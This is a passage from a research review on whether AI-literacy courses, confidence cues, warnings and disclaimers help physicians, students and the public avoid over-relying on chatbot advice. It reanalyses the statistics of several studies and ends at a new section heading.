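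- red if the average was below ChatGPT's stated accuracy on the datasets
- orange if it was above that figure but below 100%
- green only if all three models gave 100%

Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without them (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9, *p* = 0.016). The effect is probably real, but the interval includes benefits too small to matter much in practice. If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, it would be about 15 points on each. Some of it may have come from the sound cases, if a reassuring rating stopped physicians from abandoning good advice. That would also improve appropriate reliance, but not error detection.

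All 72 physicians had taken the course, so the comparison shows that they could still improve after it. It doesn't show that a cue works better than a course, or that a cue would help physicians who hadn't taken one. Learning how language models fail may have helped these physicians interpret the ratings.

### What a cue adds to a course

A course can teach a physician that ChatGPT sometimes overlooks a detail in the patient's history, but she still has to decide which recommendations to check, and if she checks them all, using ChatGPT may save her no time. The light gives her information about a specific recommendation while she can still act on it. In the terms of the consultants' experiment, the course is like a general caution about problem-solving, while the light is like a note that a particular answer may be wrong.

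Only the light does this, because the accuracy figure was the same in all six cases. In that way, the figure is like the general warnings that researchers have tried on lay people in medical scenarios. It could even have been falsely reassuring, since only half of the recommendations in the trial were sound and any benchmark figure well above 50% overstated their reliability. The researchers tested the figure and the light together, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the 7.6 points.

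How useful a red light is also depends on how common errors are. Suppose, for illustration, that the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 20% of right ones. When half of all recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, 80% of red lights mark a real error. If a clinic's AI is wrong only 5% of the time, then among 1,000 recommendations, 40 of the 50 wrong ones get a red light, but so do 190 of the 950 right ones. Only 40 of the 230 red lights, or 17%, mark a real error. The light distinguishes right from wrong recommendations as well as before, but most red lights would be false alarms, and physicians might stop paying attention to them.

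Planted errors probably also made the light look better than it would in ordinary use. The researchers had altered ChatGPT's recommendations, so the raters were judging mistakes that none of them had made. In ordinary use, if GPT-5.1 misreads a case when it writes the recommendation, it may well misread the case again when it rates it. Claude and Gemini might make the same mistake, especially where a case closely resembles a more common disease. Averaging the ratings helps much less when the models' mistakes are the same.

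The average can also hide a useful disagreement. If ChatGPT's stated accuracy were 85%, and two models rated a recommendation at 95% while the third detected a problem and rated it at 70%, the average would be just under 87% and the light would be orange.

### When the cue is wrong

An error marked with a green light could be more dangerous than an unmarked one, because the light gives the physician an apparent reason to stop checking. The researchers tried to limit this risk by reserving green for complete confidence from all three models and by keeping the standard warnings on screen. The overall gain of 7.6 points suggests that wrong lights did not cancel the benefit in this trial, but an average can't show what happened in the cases where the lights were misleading.

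Research on another cue, cited sources, gives some idea of the risk. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model that cited sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the model. They also judged whether each cited source supported the model's answer. When they had been wrong and the model was right, they switched to its answer 34% of the time without a supporting source and 77% of the time with one. But when they had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 92% of the time without a supporting source and only 35% of the time with one.

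Physicians were therefore more likely to accept both good and bad advice when it came with a citation. They did check the sources in some sense, since they had to rate them, but this did not protect them from bad advice. The causation may partly run the other way, because someone already inclined to accept an answer may be more willing to judge that a source supports it. The study did not randomly assign supporting sources, so it can't show how much of the change they caused. The drop from 92% to 35% is still a reason to measure what physicians do when a green light is wrong before hospitals adopt one.

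Extra information can also fail to help even when it is not wrong. Jabbour and colleagues gave physicians systematically biased AI recommendations, and added visual explanations of the AI's output. The biased advice reduced accuracy, and the explanations did not remove the effect, according to *AI Consilium* (2026). Such explanations come from the same system as the faulty advice, and the physician still has to recognise the error herself. With the traffic light, she has less to judge because other models have done some of the judging. Its value therefore depends mostly on how good those models are, and only partly on what she learned in a course.

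### Medical students after a lecture on AI's limits

In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) piloted an exercise with second-year medical students who had not yet started their clinical placements. After an introductory lecture on the capabilities and limitations of AI, the students worked on a diagnostic case in a web application, ranking the possible diagnoses before and after consulting an AI chatbot. They also rated how much the AI had influenced them.

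In a sample of 185 students, accuracy rose after they used the chatbot, mainly among those who had done poorly at first. It improved for 65 students, fell for 26 and stayed the same for 94. The chatbot may not have caused all of the gain, because the students who had done poorly had the most room to improve and a second attempt at a case can help even without AI.

Students whose accuracy improved and students whose accuracy fell both rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. Hayden and colleagues conclude that students did not appear to reliably distinguish helpful from harmful influence, which they consider consistent with automation bias. The ratings are weaker evidence for this than the conclusion suggests, because the researchers asked how much the AI had influenced students' reasoning, and a student could report a strong influence while suspecting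 that the AI had misled her.

Students gave both rankings after the lecture, so the exercise can't show what the lecture contributed. The difference between the rankings reflects access to the chatbot and a second look at the case. Hayden and colleagues suggest combining coursework on AI's limits with practice cases and teacher-led discussion. The discussion may be the most useful part, since a student whose ranking got worse could find out which advice had misled her.

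## School students taught how language models fail

Unlike the physicians' trials, two studies of school students included a control group that did the same tasks without the lesson. In Estonia, final-year students who read a short text about ChatGPT's weaknesses became less willing to accept its answers, including the right ones. In France, younger students who attended a two-hour workshop got slightly better results with a chatbot, but it isn't clear that they noticed more wrong answers.

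### Eight puzzles, half with wrong answers

Puppart and Aru ran their experiment online in October 2024, with students aged 18 and 19 from ten schools. Estonia has been integrating AI into its schools since 2025, according to the Estonian Human Development Report's *Smart use of artificial intelligence requires human intelligence* (2026). Whether a short lesson protects students is therefore a practical question there.

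The researchers randomly assigned students to read a full text or a control text. Both introduced ChatGPT and its strengths, and the control text ended there. The full text also explained how ChatGPT predicts the next word, how to write prompts, and which failure modes to expect. One of its screenshots of real errors showed ChatGPT describing an Estonian statesman as an Olympic wrestler. The text also warned that ChatGPT can fail at simple maths and logic, and that it presents wrong answers confidently. Students spent an average of 4.3 minutes on the full text and 0.9 minutes on the control text.

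The students then tried eight maths puzzles from a competition for students four or five years younger. A screenshot below each puzzle showed GPT-4o's solution, which was right for four puzzles and wrong for the other four. Students decided whether to use ChatGPT's answer, and those who declined chose from four other options.

The researchers picked wrong solutions that looked trustworthy at first but contained errors a careful reader should catch. In one puzzle, Tiit believes his clock is five minutes fast, and he thinks the time is 12:00. His clock must show 12:05, but ChatGPT began by saying it showed 11:55. In another, ChatGPT calculated that an object weighed −200 grams. Of the 36 students in the analysis, 18 accepted the answer to the clock puzzle and 19 accepted the one that relied on a negative weight.

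*Gümnaasiumiõpilaste liigne tuginemine ChatGPT valedele soovitustele* (Puppart, 2025), an Estonian student paper on the same experiment, argues that final-year students could recognise such errors even if they couldn't solve the puzzles. This is plausible for the negative weight. It also means the puzzles tested error detection more directly than the consultants' brand case did, because students could see ChatGPT's faulty reasoning.

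### Less acceptance of right and wrong answers

The taught students accepted slightly fewer wrong answers than the control group, but also many fewer right ones. The counts below are calculated from the percentages Puppart and Aru report.

| | Taught group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 19 | 17 |
| Wrong answers accepted (over-reliance) | 37 of 76 (48.7%) | 38 of 68 (55.9%) |
| Right answers rejected (under-reliance) | 28 of 76 (36.8%) | 13 of 68 (19.1%) |
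| Right answers accepted | 48 of 76 (63.2%) | 55 of 68 (80.9%) |
| Gap between right and wrong answers accepted | 14.5 points | 25.0 points |

The gap in the last row is a simple measure of how well students told right answers from wrong ones. A student who judged every answer correctly would score 100 points, and one who accepted answers at random would score about zero. Neither group did well, and the taught group did worse.

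The answers that taught students rejected were wrong 58% of the time (39 of 67), compared with 70% (30 of 43) for the control group. Overall, the taught group correctly accepted or rejected answers in 57% of cases, compared with 62.5% for the control group. The text therefore led students to accept fewer answers without making them better at choosing which to accept.

Students in the taught group nevertheless agreed more strongly than the control group that they were now better informed about how to use ChatGPT wisely, averaging 3.42 against 2.77 on a four-point scale (*p* = .030). They reported knowing hardly any more about its limitations than the control group did (2.95 against 2.77, *p* = .577), although the text covered these at length. Puppart and Aru suggest that students may already have known about them. If so, the lesson mostly repeated a warning that had not been protecting students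 from ChatGPT's errors.

Their argument against general distrust as an explanation for the extra rejections is less convincing. They argue that distrust should also have reduced over-reliance, but over-reliance did fall by 7 points, and the experiment was too small to show whether this was a real effect. A better explanation, from Puppart's own paper, is that the text may have taught students a rule of thumb not to trust ChatGPT when unsure. Students following that rule would accept fewer answers, both right and wrong, which fits the results.

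### What 36 students can show

Puppart and Aru correctly conclude that the text did not significantly reduce over-reliance. However, the 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from a reduction of about 27 points to an increase of about 13, so the data are also compatible with a large benefit.

With groups of 19 and 17 students, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about *d* = 0.9 or larger, where *d* is the difference between the group averages divided by the typical spread among students. Here that means a reduction of about 26 points, which would cut over-reliance roughly in half. The experiment would usually have missed a smaller benefit, of the kind one might reasonably hope for from four minutes of reading.

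The reported *p*-value of .236 for over-reliance also appears to be one-sided, meaning that it counts only chance results in the predicted direction. This would fit Puppart's hypothesis that the taught group would over-rely less. A two-sided test on the same figures gives about .47. The *p*-value for under-reliance, .025, is already two-sided, so the two are not directly comparable. The correction doesn't change the conclusion, but it makes the evidence for a benefit look even weaker.

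The increase in under-reliance is better supported, though the interval is wide, from about 2 to 33 points. It is less clear whether the text made students worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The 10.5-point drop in the gap would have a standard error of about 12 points if each student's over-reliance and under-reliance were unrelated. The standard error would be smaller if, as seems likely, students who accepted more wrong answers also accepted more right ones, but the drop could still be due to chance.

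The way the researchers chose and prepared the groups may also have exaggerated the fall in acceptance. They excluded five students, about a fifth of the taught group, for reading the full text in under 30 seconds, but excluded nobody for rushing the control text. Students who rush may accept more of whatever they see, so excluding them only from the taught group could have lowered its acceptance rate. The control group had just read about ChatGPT's strengths but not its weaknesses, so they may have trusted it more than students who had read nothing.

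When a student rejected ChatGPT's answer, the researchers removed it from the options so that students would engage with the solution instead of routinely declining it and working alone. When ChatGPT was right, this left four wrong options. A student who declined a right answer because she wanted to solve the puzzle herself might then reach the same answer and find it missing. The researchers would count her refusal as under-reliance, although she may not have distrusted ChatGPT. Finding her answer missing might also have changed how she treated the next recommendation.

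The missing option also makes the students' final scores hard to interpret. Students ended up with the right answer in 43% of cases, though they would have scored 50% by accepting every solution. Some of the shortfall comes from the 41 cases where they rejected a right answer and could no longer choose it. But students also struggled when the right answer was available. After rejecting ChatGPT's solutions to the clock and weight puzzles, they chose correctly in only 3 of 35 cases, fewer than random guessing would produce.

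### Slower decisions

Students who took longer to judge wrong answers tended to accept fewer of them (a correlation of −0.41, *p* = .013). Puppart and Aru connect this to fast thinking, the habit of settling for a plausible answer without working through it. If they are right, teaching students to slow down should help them catch errors.

But students who took longer over right answers also tended to reject more of them (0.35, *p* = .038). Together, the correlations suggest that slower students were more inclined to reject answers, whether or not they were better at judging them. Puppart suggests another explanation for the second correlation, that more able students recognised the right answers quickly because those puzzles were easier. Students may also have taken longer over answers because they already doubted them.

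The text doesn't seem to have slowed students down. Both groups took about a minute and a half per decision, and the taught group was slightly faster.

### A two-hour workshop in a French school

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a much longer lesson on students aged 13 to 15. The analysis covers 116 students at one middle school, of whom 76 had attended a workshop two days before the test and 40 had received no training.

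The workshop covered how language models generate text and why they go wrong, including hallucination, bias and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user). Students also learned to give the chatbot context, request step-by-step explanations, ask follow-up questions, and check whether answers were plausible and consistent. The instructor alternated short explanations with guided practice and student discussion.

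In the test, each student had 90 minutes to complete six science exercises with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini. The exercises came from an earlier study, *Investigating Middle School Students’ Question-Asking and Answer-Evaluation Skills When Using ChatGPT* (Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues, 2025), in which middle-school students had difficulty choosing good prompts and challenging poor answers. Each exercise came with a suggested prompt. Three prompts contained the details the chatbot needed, and three deliberately left some out, making a vague or incomplete reply likely. Students did not know about this difference. They could use the suggested prompt or write their own, and ask further questions. They rated the chatbot's reply and then wrote an answer in their own words.

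The trained students averaged 11.38 out of 20 for their final answers, against 10.29 for the untrained students (*p* = .040). Clerc and colleagues report a small effect size, *r* = .19. A randomly chosen trained student would outscore a randomly chosen untrained student about 62% of the time, counting ties as half. The *p*-value comes from a test that compares the ranking of students' scores. A 95% interval for the difference in average scores runs from about −0.2 to 2.4 points, which includes zero, so the evidence for better answers is fairly thin.

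The other effects were larger:

| Response to prompts that lacked detail | Trained | Untrained | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the suggested prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% | .044 |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting it | 59.2% | 27.9% | < .001 |

The difference in follow-up questions is the study's most impressive result. Trained students did not ask more follow-up questions after well-specified prompts, so they weren't just following an instruction to keep asking. They seem to have noticed that some replies were inadequate and known what to do next.

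Trained students' answers also scored about 5 points higher out of 20 when they asked follow-up questions, but untrained students' answers did not. By a rough estimate, this could account for most of the 1.1-point difference in average score between the groups. Half the exercises had prompts that lacked detail. Trained students accepted about half of those prompts and asked follow-up questions in 59% of those cases, or roughly 15% of all exercises. Five extra points on 15% of the exercises would add about 0.8 points to the average score. This assumes that the questions caused the better answers, but more capable or more interested students may have asked more of them.

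Clerc and colleagues do not report assigning students at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. The two groups had similar attitudes to AI on a questionnaire, but the scores did not predict performance, so this is weak evidence that the groups were comparable. Testing students' science knowledge beforehand would have been a better check. The trained students also had to attend two sessions near the end of the school year, while the untrained students had to attend only one. Another 27 students attended the workshop but missed the test, and those who came to both may have been more motivated than the untrained students.

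### Did students detect more wrong answers?

Clerc and colleagues write that the trained students judged the correctness of the chatbot's replies more accurately. Their evidence is that both groups judged replies more accurately after well-specified prompts than after prompts that lacked detail, and this difference was larger in the trained group (*p* = .012).

A larger difference doesn't mean that students caught more errors. The researchers report that the improvement came in judgements after well-specified prompts, which are the most likely to produce good replies. Students may have become more willing to accept good replies as good. That would be a benefit, and the opposite of what happened in Estonia, but it would reduce under-reliance instead of over-reliance. To show that students detected more errors, the researchers would need to report how many of the wrong replies each group accepted.

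The two groups also saw different replies, because students wrote many of their own prompts and follow-up questions and the chatbot generated a new reply each time. Trained students who improved a prompt may have seen fewer wrong replies than untrained students did, and that alone could have raised their final scores.

The researchers controlled the suggested prompts, so they could test students' judgment of these more directly. They calculated *d′*, which measures how well people tell two kinds of item apart, regardless of how readily they reject things in general. The trained students scored slightly higher, but not significantly so. They rejected more suggested prompts overall, but there is only weak evidence that they were better at choosing which ones to reject. The Estonian students also accepted less of what they were offered without becoming clearly better at judging it.

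Clerc and colleagues acknowledge this in their discussion, attributing the benefit to "improved responses to detected problems more than improved detection itself". This seems right, and is more modest than the claim in their abstract. It also limits how much we can expect the workshop to help with hallucinations. Students can usually see that a reply is vague, and can improve it if they know what to ask next, but nothing in a fluent reply shows them that a fact is invented. A lesson on how to respond to problems won't help a student who doesn't suspect one.

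### Teaching students to monitor their own thinking

The workshop is partly an attempt to teach metacognition, which means monitoring and regulating one's own thinking. A student who monitors her understanding may realise that she can't explain the chatbot's reply and question it for that reason. This could work even when she knows little about how that model fails. But noticing that she doesn't understand a reply is different from noticing that it is wrong, since she may be confused by a correct explanation or find a false one clear.

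Most of the evidence for this kind of teaching comes from students' self-reports. *Experiential Versus Instructional Approaches for Eliciting Metacognitive Awareness in AI-Assisted Learning* (Benazet i Montobbio, Rotter and Hernández-Leo, 2026) compared two ways of teaching 126 first-year engineering students to learn with AI. One group attended a two-hour lecture, and the other spent the same time on a shorter explanation and practical exercises. In one exercise, students copied a complete solution from a chatbot, did something unrelated, and then tried a similar problem alone, to let them see how little they had learned from copying.

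Immediately afterwards, the students who had done the exercises reported knowing more about effective strategies than those who had attended the lecture. Five weeks later, the two groups reported knowing about the same amount. By then, the students who had done the exercises also reported regulating their own thinking more than before, which the researchers take as a sign that such skills develop slowly. However, both groups had been taught, so an ordinary term at university could also have caused the increase.

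In the French study, however, students' ratings of their own metacognition had almost no correlation with their exercise scores (0.04), and training had no detectable effect on their self-reported attitudes to AI. If Clerc and colleagues had relied on questionnaires, they would have missed the change in follow-up questions.

*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports a more objective test, with 704 participants. Some received metacognitive feedback while they used a language model, and everyone later answered test questions and rated their confidence. The researchers measured how often a person's correct answers received higher confidence than their wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.75 with the feedback, 0.70 with AI alone and 0.75 without AI, and the differences among the study's five conditions were well within what chance could produce (*p*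 = .662). The feedback did not measurably improve people's ability to tell when their own answers were right. Judging a chatbot's answers is a different task, but the result is a reason not to assume that prompting people to reflect will improve their judgement.

### Why the two studies came out differently

The simplest explanation is that the researchers measured different things. Puppart and Aru asked students to accept or reject a fixed answer, while the French researchers let students improve the answer and then graded the result. The Estonian text also advised students to ask ChatGPT the same question several times and to request its reasoning, but they had only a screenshot and could do neither. Puppart notes that the experiment could not measure any benefit from writing better prompts. If students in both countries became warier without getting better at spotting errors, only the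 French students could have used that wariness to improve an answer.

Practice could matter as well. A student who has rehearsed follow-up questions can ask one when a reply seems inadequate, whereas a student who has only read about hallucinations may know only to reject the reply. This fits the large difference in follow-up questions. But the French workshop combined practice with explanation and discussion, and no group received the explanation alone, so the study can't show how much the practice contributed.

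Lesson length is a weaker explanation. Students can learn much more in two hours than in four minutes, and the effect of the French workshop lasted at least two days. But Puppart and Aru cite earlier experiments in which short texts reduced over-reliance, and a half-hour overview did not help the consultants find the right brand.

The French students were younger, so they may have had more to learn about chatbots, but they may also have found it harder to judge a confident reply. The Estonians were 18 and may already have known what they were taught. The subject matters too, because a maths puzzle contains everything needed to check the solution, whereas a student may need outside knowledge to see that a science answer is wrong. On that basis, errors should have been easier to catch in Estonia, which makes the result there more discouraging.

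Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly assigning students of the same age to the text, the workshop or an unrelated lesson, and then giving them all both tasks. If the workshop improved results only on the exercises where students could question the chatbot, it would have helped them use the chatbot better. If workshop students also accepted fewer wrong answers on the fixed puzzles, without rejecting more right ones, they would have learned to detect errors.

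The fixed puzzles would also guard against the false conclusion that a well-written prompt guarantees a true answer. Students could draw that conclusion from the French exercises, where poor replies tended to follow poor prompts. The Estonian students saw wrong answers to puzzles that the researchers had given ChatGPT in full, with an instruction to solve them correctly. A classroom tool described in *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) ties errors to poor prompts even more closely than the French exercises did. Children write instructions for a chatbot, and another model grades the instructions for clarity, detail and coherence. If any grade is low, the tool rewrites the chatbot's replies without telling the children, making them materially wrong but still fluent, so that the children can practise noticing convincing errors. The errors stop once the instructions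 are good enough, so children could draw the same false conclusion.

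## General warnings that the AI may be wrong

The Estonian and French students learned something about how language models fail. Most users get much less, often a single sentence saying that the AI can make mistakes. Several research teams have tested such warnings in randomised experiments, and found that they reduced over-reliance in some experiments and had little or no measurable effect in others. The effect seems to depend largely on whether people could have judged the answer without the AI.

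### Errors that anyone could see

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran three experiments in which a simulated AI helped people diagnose a fictional disease. Participants classified images of tissue samples as positive or negative according to whether most of the cells were dark or light. They practised with feedback first, and the researchers excluded anyone who couldn't do the task.

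Participants then classified 60 samples with the AI's recommendation displayed above each one. The AI was right about 50 samples and wrong about the other ten, which all had the same 60–40 split between the colours. Afterwards, participants classified 25 more samples with the AI switched off.

The groups differed in what they read beforehand. In the first experiment, one group of university students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about accuracy. In the other two experiments, some online participants read that AI systems "are not infallible, they can also be biased and make erroneous recommendations", and others did not.

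| Experiment and message | Participants | Errors on samples the AI got wrong | Errors on the same kind of sample with the AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: nothing about accuracy | 59 | 29% | 19% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 52 | 20% | 13% |
| 1: "20% wrong" | 64 | 13% | 7% |
| 2: no warning | 98 | 30% | 28% |
| 2: general warning | 100 | 17% | 14% |
| 3: no warning | 84 | 35% | 24% |
| 3: general warning | 81 | 32% | 15% |
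| 3: general warning, no AI advice | 78 | 4% | 6% |

There were only two possible answers, so anyone who made an error on a sample the AI got wrong had given the AI's answer. Unlike the Estonian text, the warnings did not make people reject right answers more often. When the AI was right, every group that received its advice made errors only about 1 to 2% of the time. The messages in the first two experiments therefore seem to have made people better at telling right advice from wrong.

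### "20% wrong" or "80% correct"

Vicente and Matute conclude that developers should emphasise the risk of error rather than accuracy. Their first experiment is good evidence that "20% wrong" works better than saying nothing, but weak evidence that it works better than "80% correct". The difference between the two messages, 13% versus 20%, could easily be due to chance. A 95% interval for this difference, calculated from the reported figures, runs from about 18 points in favour of "20% wrong" to about 5 points against it.

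The researchers rely on the finding that the "20% wrong" group differed significantly from the uninformed group while the "80% correct" group did not. But one result can be significant and another not, even when the two differ little. In earlier experiments by Kim and Song, which the researchers cite, people accepted less advice when they had a figure for the AI's performance, whichever way it was worded.

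The groups' awareness of how often the AI was wrong doesn't explain the differences between them either. Afterwards, the uninformed group estimated that 22% of the AI's recommendations had been wrong, which was closer to the true figure of 17% than either informed group's estimate. Yet the uninformed group had followed more of the wrong advice than either informed group. Its members seem to have noticed that the AI made errors while still accepting particular ones.

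### The same warning, tested twice

The general warning cut errors from 30% to 17% in the second experiment, but only from 35% to 32% in the third, which was designed to replicate the second. The reductions were about 12 points (95% interval roughly 3 to 22) and 3 points (from 15 points fewer errors to 9 points more), and chance could easily produce a gap of that size between them. Combining the two results, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a reduction of about 9 points, with an interval from 1 to 16. The warning probably reduces errors on this task, but by less than the second experiment alone would suggest.

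In the third experiment, participants without AI advice classified 97% of all samples correctly, while the AI got only 83% right, so people with the AI would have done better to ignore it. Even after reading the warning, they followed its wrong advice about a third of the time, on samples that people working alone almost always got right. Lack of skill can't explain these errors, which look like automation bias, the problem a reminder to check ought to address.

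In the researchers' earlier study, *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people who had worked with the faulty AI kept making its characteristic mistake after its advice stopped. The warning cut this carry-over from 28% to 14% in the second experiment. In the third, the rates were 24% without the warning and 15% with it, but the difference was not significant.

### Asking people to be sceptical

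In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) tried a stronger message on harder tasks. Their 131 participants sorted images into two categories, first alone and then, in a later session, with advice from a simulated AI. In one scenario, the images were geometric shapes, and participants had to work out from examples how colour, curvature and proportions determined the category. In the other, they judged whether pictures of faces and everyday objects were real photographs or AI-generated. The researchers ran each scenario once in a laboratory and once online.

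The AI's advice was right about 90% of the time at first, then 75%, 60% and 45% of the time in successive blocks of 24 images, before returning to 90%. Everyone read that the AI was good at the task but might make some errors. The sceptical group also read that some errors could be obvious to humans, that intuition was a useful guide to the others, and that they should remain cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

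The researchers used *d′* to measure how well people told the two categories of image apart. With the AI's advice, *d′* rose by 0.85 in the sceptical group and 0.89 in the other, and the 95% intervals for these gains overlap almost entirely. Correct advice raised *d′* by 1.4 in the sceptical group and 1.5 in the other, a small difference that is probably real. Incorrect advice lowered it by 0.64 in the sceptical group and 0.68 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

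The instruction barely changed how often people accepted the AI's recommendations. The sceptical group accepted 44.2% of wrong recommendations, against 46.0% in the other group, and rejected 14.9% of right ones, against 14.1%. The abstract's claim that the instruction "worsens" performance is too strong for differences this small. In a summary for TRR 318, his research centre at Paderborn University, Peters more accurately writes that it had "hardly any impact" on how people used the advice. The sceptical group did better in only one of the four sub-experiments, the laboratory version with shapes, and did worse in the online version of the same task.

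The experiment may understate the value of warnings because it compared a strong warning with a milder one that also said the AI could make errors. Participants also read the instruction only before judging the 216 images.

Participants reported less trust and more distrust in the AI after its accuracy had dropped well below 75%, and their trust did not recover when the advice improved. But this apparently didn't make them better at using the advice. Peters and Scharlau had expected people to perform better after seeing so many errors, but *d′* returned to about 2, the same as before the decline.

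### Disclaimers beside each answer

People may forget an instruction they read once, which is one argument for showing a disclaimer with every answer. Bo and colleagues tested such a disclaimer in an experiment with 400 online participants, using advice generated by GPT-4o. The disclaimer began "Remember to verify this information" and explained that the model might not know the user's full context. A comparison group saw the same advice without it. A third group saw advice with uncertain words highlighted, and a fourth saw an argument that supported an answer without stating it.

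Each participant attempted two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. The advice on the logic questions was right half the time. The rates below include only cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice.

| Logic questions | No intervention | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Unstated answer |
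|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 56% | 44% | 38% | 37% |
| Under-reliance | 34% | 29% | 48% | 42% |
| Reliance on right advice, divided by reliance on wrong advice | 1.17 | 1.62 | 1.35 | 1.54 |

Highlighting and unstated answers reduced over-reliance the most, but people in those groups also tended to reject more good advice. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio in the last row (*p* = .04). Over-reliance and under-reliance both fell with the disclaimer, but the drop in under-reliance was not statistically significant (*p* = .2). Bo and colleagues nonetheless describe the disclaimer as reducing both, and Puppart and Aru, who ran the Estonian experiment, cite it that way.

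The evidence for the improved ratio is also weaker than it first appears. The reported *p*-values seem to be one-sided, because they are about .5 where two groups had the same rate, and a two-sided test would give a value close to 1. If so, the two-sided values would be about .08 for the ratio and .10 for the fall in over-reliance. The ratio was also the most favourable of twelve such comparisons, across three interventions and several measures of reliance, so a result like this could well occur by chance.

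The disclaimer also did not significantly improve final answers. Participants answered only 36% of the logic questions correctly before they saw any advice, so those who rejected a wrong recommendation often kept their own wrong answer. This counted as appropriate reliance in the experiment, though it did not raise their scores.

In the jar task, the disclaimer made people move their estimates less towards the advice (*p* = .03), but it didn't clearly improve their choice of which advice to follow. When the researchers counted only near-total adoption of the AI's number as reliance, over-reliance fell from 32% to 21% (*p* = .02), but under-reliance rose from 53% to 61% (*p* = .2). A reminder to verify probably couldn't have done more than make participants give the advice less weight, because many of the beans were hidden and participants couldn't count them.

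Each participant saw only four pieces of advice. Bo and colleagues point out that regular chatbot users may learn to ignore a notice that never changes, so any benefit could fade.

### A warning about hallucinations

*Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that a disclaimer can make people more selective. In the study, 419 people in the United States saw 18 questions with answers from GPT-3.5. Six answers were genuine, six contained subtle fabrications and six contained obvious ones. In one example, the genuine answer gave a colour as white, the subtle version changed it to pale violet, and the obvious version made it neon green and mentioned a secret kept by space agencies. About half the participants saw a notice with each answer saying that responses "may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts".

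All participants rated the answers from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). The notice lowered ratings of both kinds of false answer but had no significant effect on ratings of genuine answers. Here the researchers directly tested whether the notice's effect depended on the kind of answer, and it did (*p* = .008). This is stronger evidence of a difference than finding a significant effect on false answers but not on genuine ones.

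The effect was very small, however. By the researchers' measure, an answer's degree of falsity accounted for 59% of the relevant variation in ratings, and the notice's effect on how ratings changed with falsity accounted for 1%. The notice also made people click "dislike" more often but had negligible effects on "like" and "share", so it might do little to stop false answers from spreading.

One plausible explanation is that a general warning leads people to act on doubts they already have. A reader who knows that an answer is right has no reason to mark it down, while one who finds a detail odd may be more willing to trust that suspicion after a warning. If so, the warning depends on the error looking odd. Nahar and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to make things up, and some of the results were conspicuous. Readers have much less reason to suspect an invented source with an ordinary title and a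 believable author.

### When a warning can help

A general warning can improve error detection only if it prompts people to check and they are able to do so. The experiments differ greatly in how well participants could check. Working alone, Vicente and Matute's participants were right 97% of the time, while Peters and Scharlau's had an average *d′* of 0.95, which corresponds to about 68% correct for someone who doesn't favour either category.

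Suppose that a warning persuades a person with 68% accuracy to ignore the advice and judge 100 images herself. Suppose also that she is equally accurate whether the AI is right or wrong. How this affects her score depends on how good the AI is:

| Accuracy of the AI | Wrong recommendations she overrules | Right recommendations she overrules | Change in her score compared with always following the AI |
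|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 of 10 | 29 of 90 | 90 to 68 |
| 45% | 37 of 55 | 14 of 45 | 45 to 68 |

With the same warning and the same scepticism, a user loses 22 points when the AI is good and gains 23 when it is bad. She would do better to overrule the AI only when she is confident, but a general warning doesn't help her judge when her confidence is justified. Someone who is right 97% of the time, as on the tissue samples, always does better by ignoring an AI that is right 83% of the time.

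The tissue task therefore makes warnings look more useful than they would often be in practice. Participants could see which colour was in the majority without the AI's help, whereas people tend to consult a chatbot about things they find difficult. A novice who asks for help with a contract may take the warning seriously, reread the answer and still not know whether a clause is enforceable.

The experiments may underestimate how much warnings help. Bo and colleagues asked participants not to use outside resources, but in everyday life people can look things up. Someone with little legal knowledge can still search for a court case that a chatbot cites and find that it doesn't exist. A warning might work much better for errors like this, especially if it told people how to check instead of just saying that mistakes are possible, but none of these experiments tested that.

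### Steering people away from risky questions

When people can't check an AI's answer, another option is to persuade them not to ask the question. Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically* with 592 Australian adults who had used ChatGPT and had no university education. They randomly assigned participants to see an animation about using ChatGPT for health questions, images with similar content, or neither.

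These materials were more specific than a disclaimer because they distinguished safer questions from riskier ones. The researchers classed questions about a health condition or what a blood test measures as lower-risk. Higher-risk questions included what a blood test result meant, requests for advice about a specific treatment, and whether symptoms required a doctor. Participants rated how likely they were to use ChatGPT for each, from 1 (definitely avoid) to 5 (definitely try).

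| Average score | Animation | Images | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to ask higher-risk questions (1–5) | 2.42 | 2.69 | 3.12 |
| Intention to ask lower-risk questions (1–5) | 3.94 | 3.90 | 3.89 |
| Knowledge of ChatGPT (0–5) | 4.13 | 3.70 | 3.14 |
| Trust in ChatGPT (1–5) | 2.58 | 2.84 | 3.17 |

The lessons made people less willing to ask ChatGPT the riskier questions but not the others, even though they trusted it less overall. This selectivity is encouraging, but participants only reported what they intended to do, and they may partly have been repeating what they had just learned.

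The trial did not measure error detection, because participants never judged an answer from ChatGPT. Avoiding a question prevents harm from a wrong answer, and may be the most sensible choice for someone who can't interpret a blood test. But participants were as willing as before to ask lower-risk questions, which ChatGPT can also get wrong, and the trial didn't test whether they would notice those mistakes.

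## Briefings on where a particular model fails

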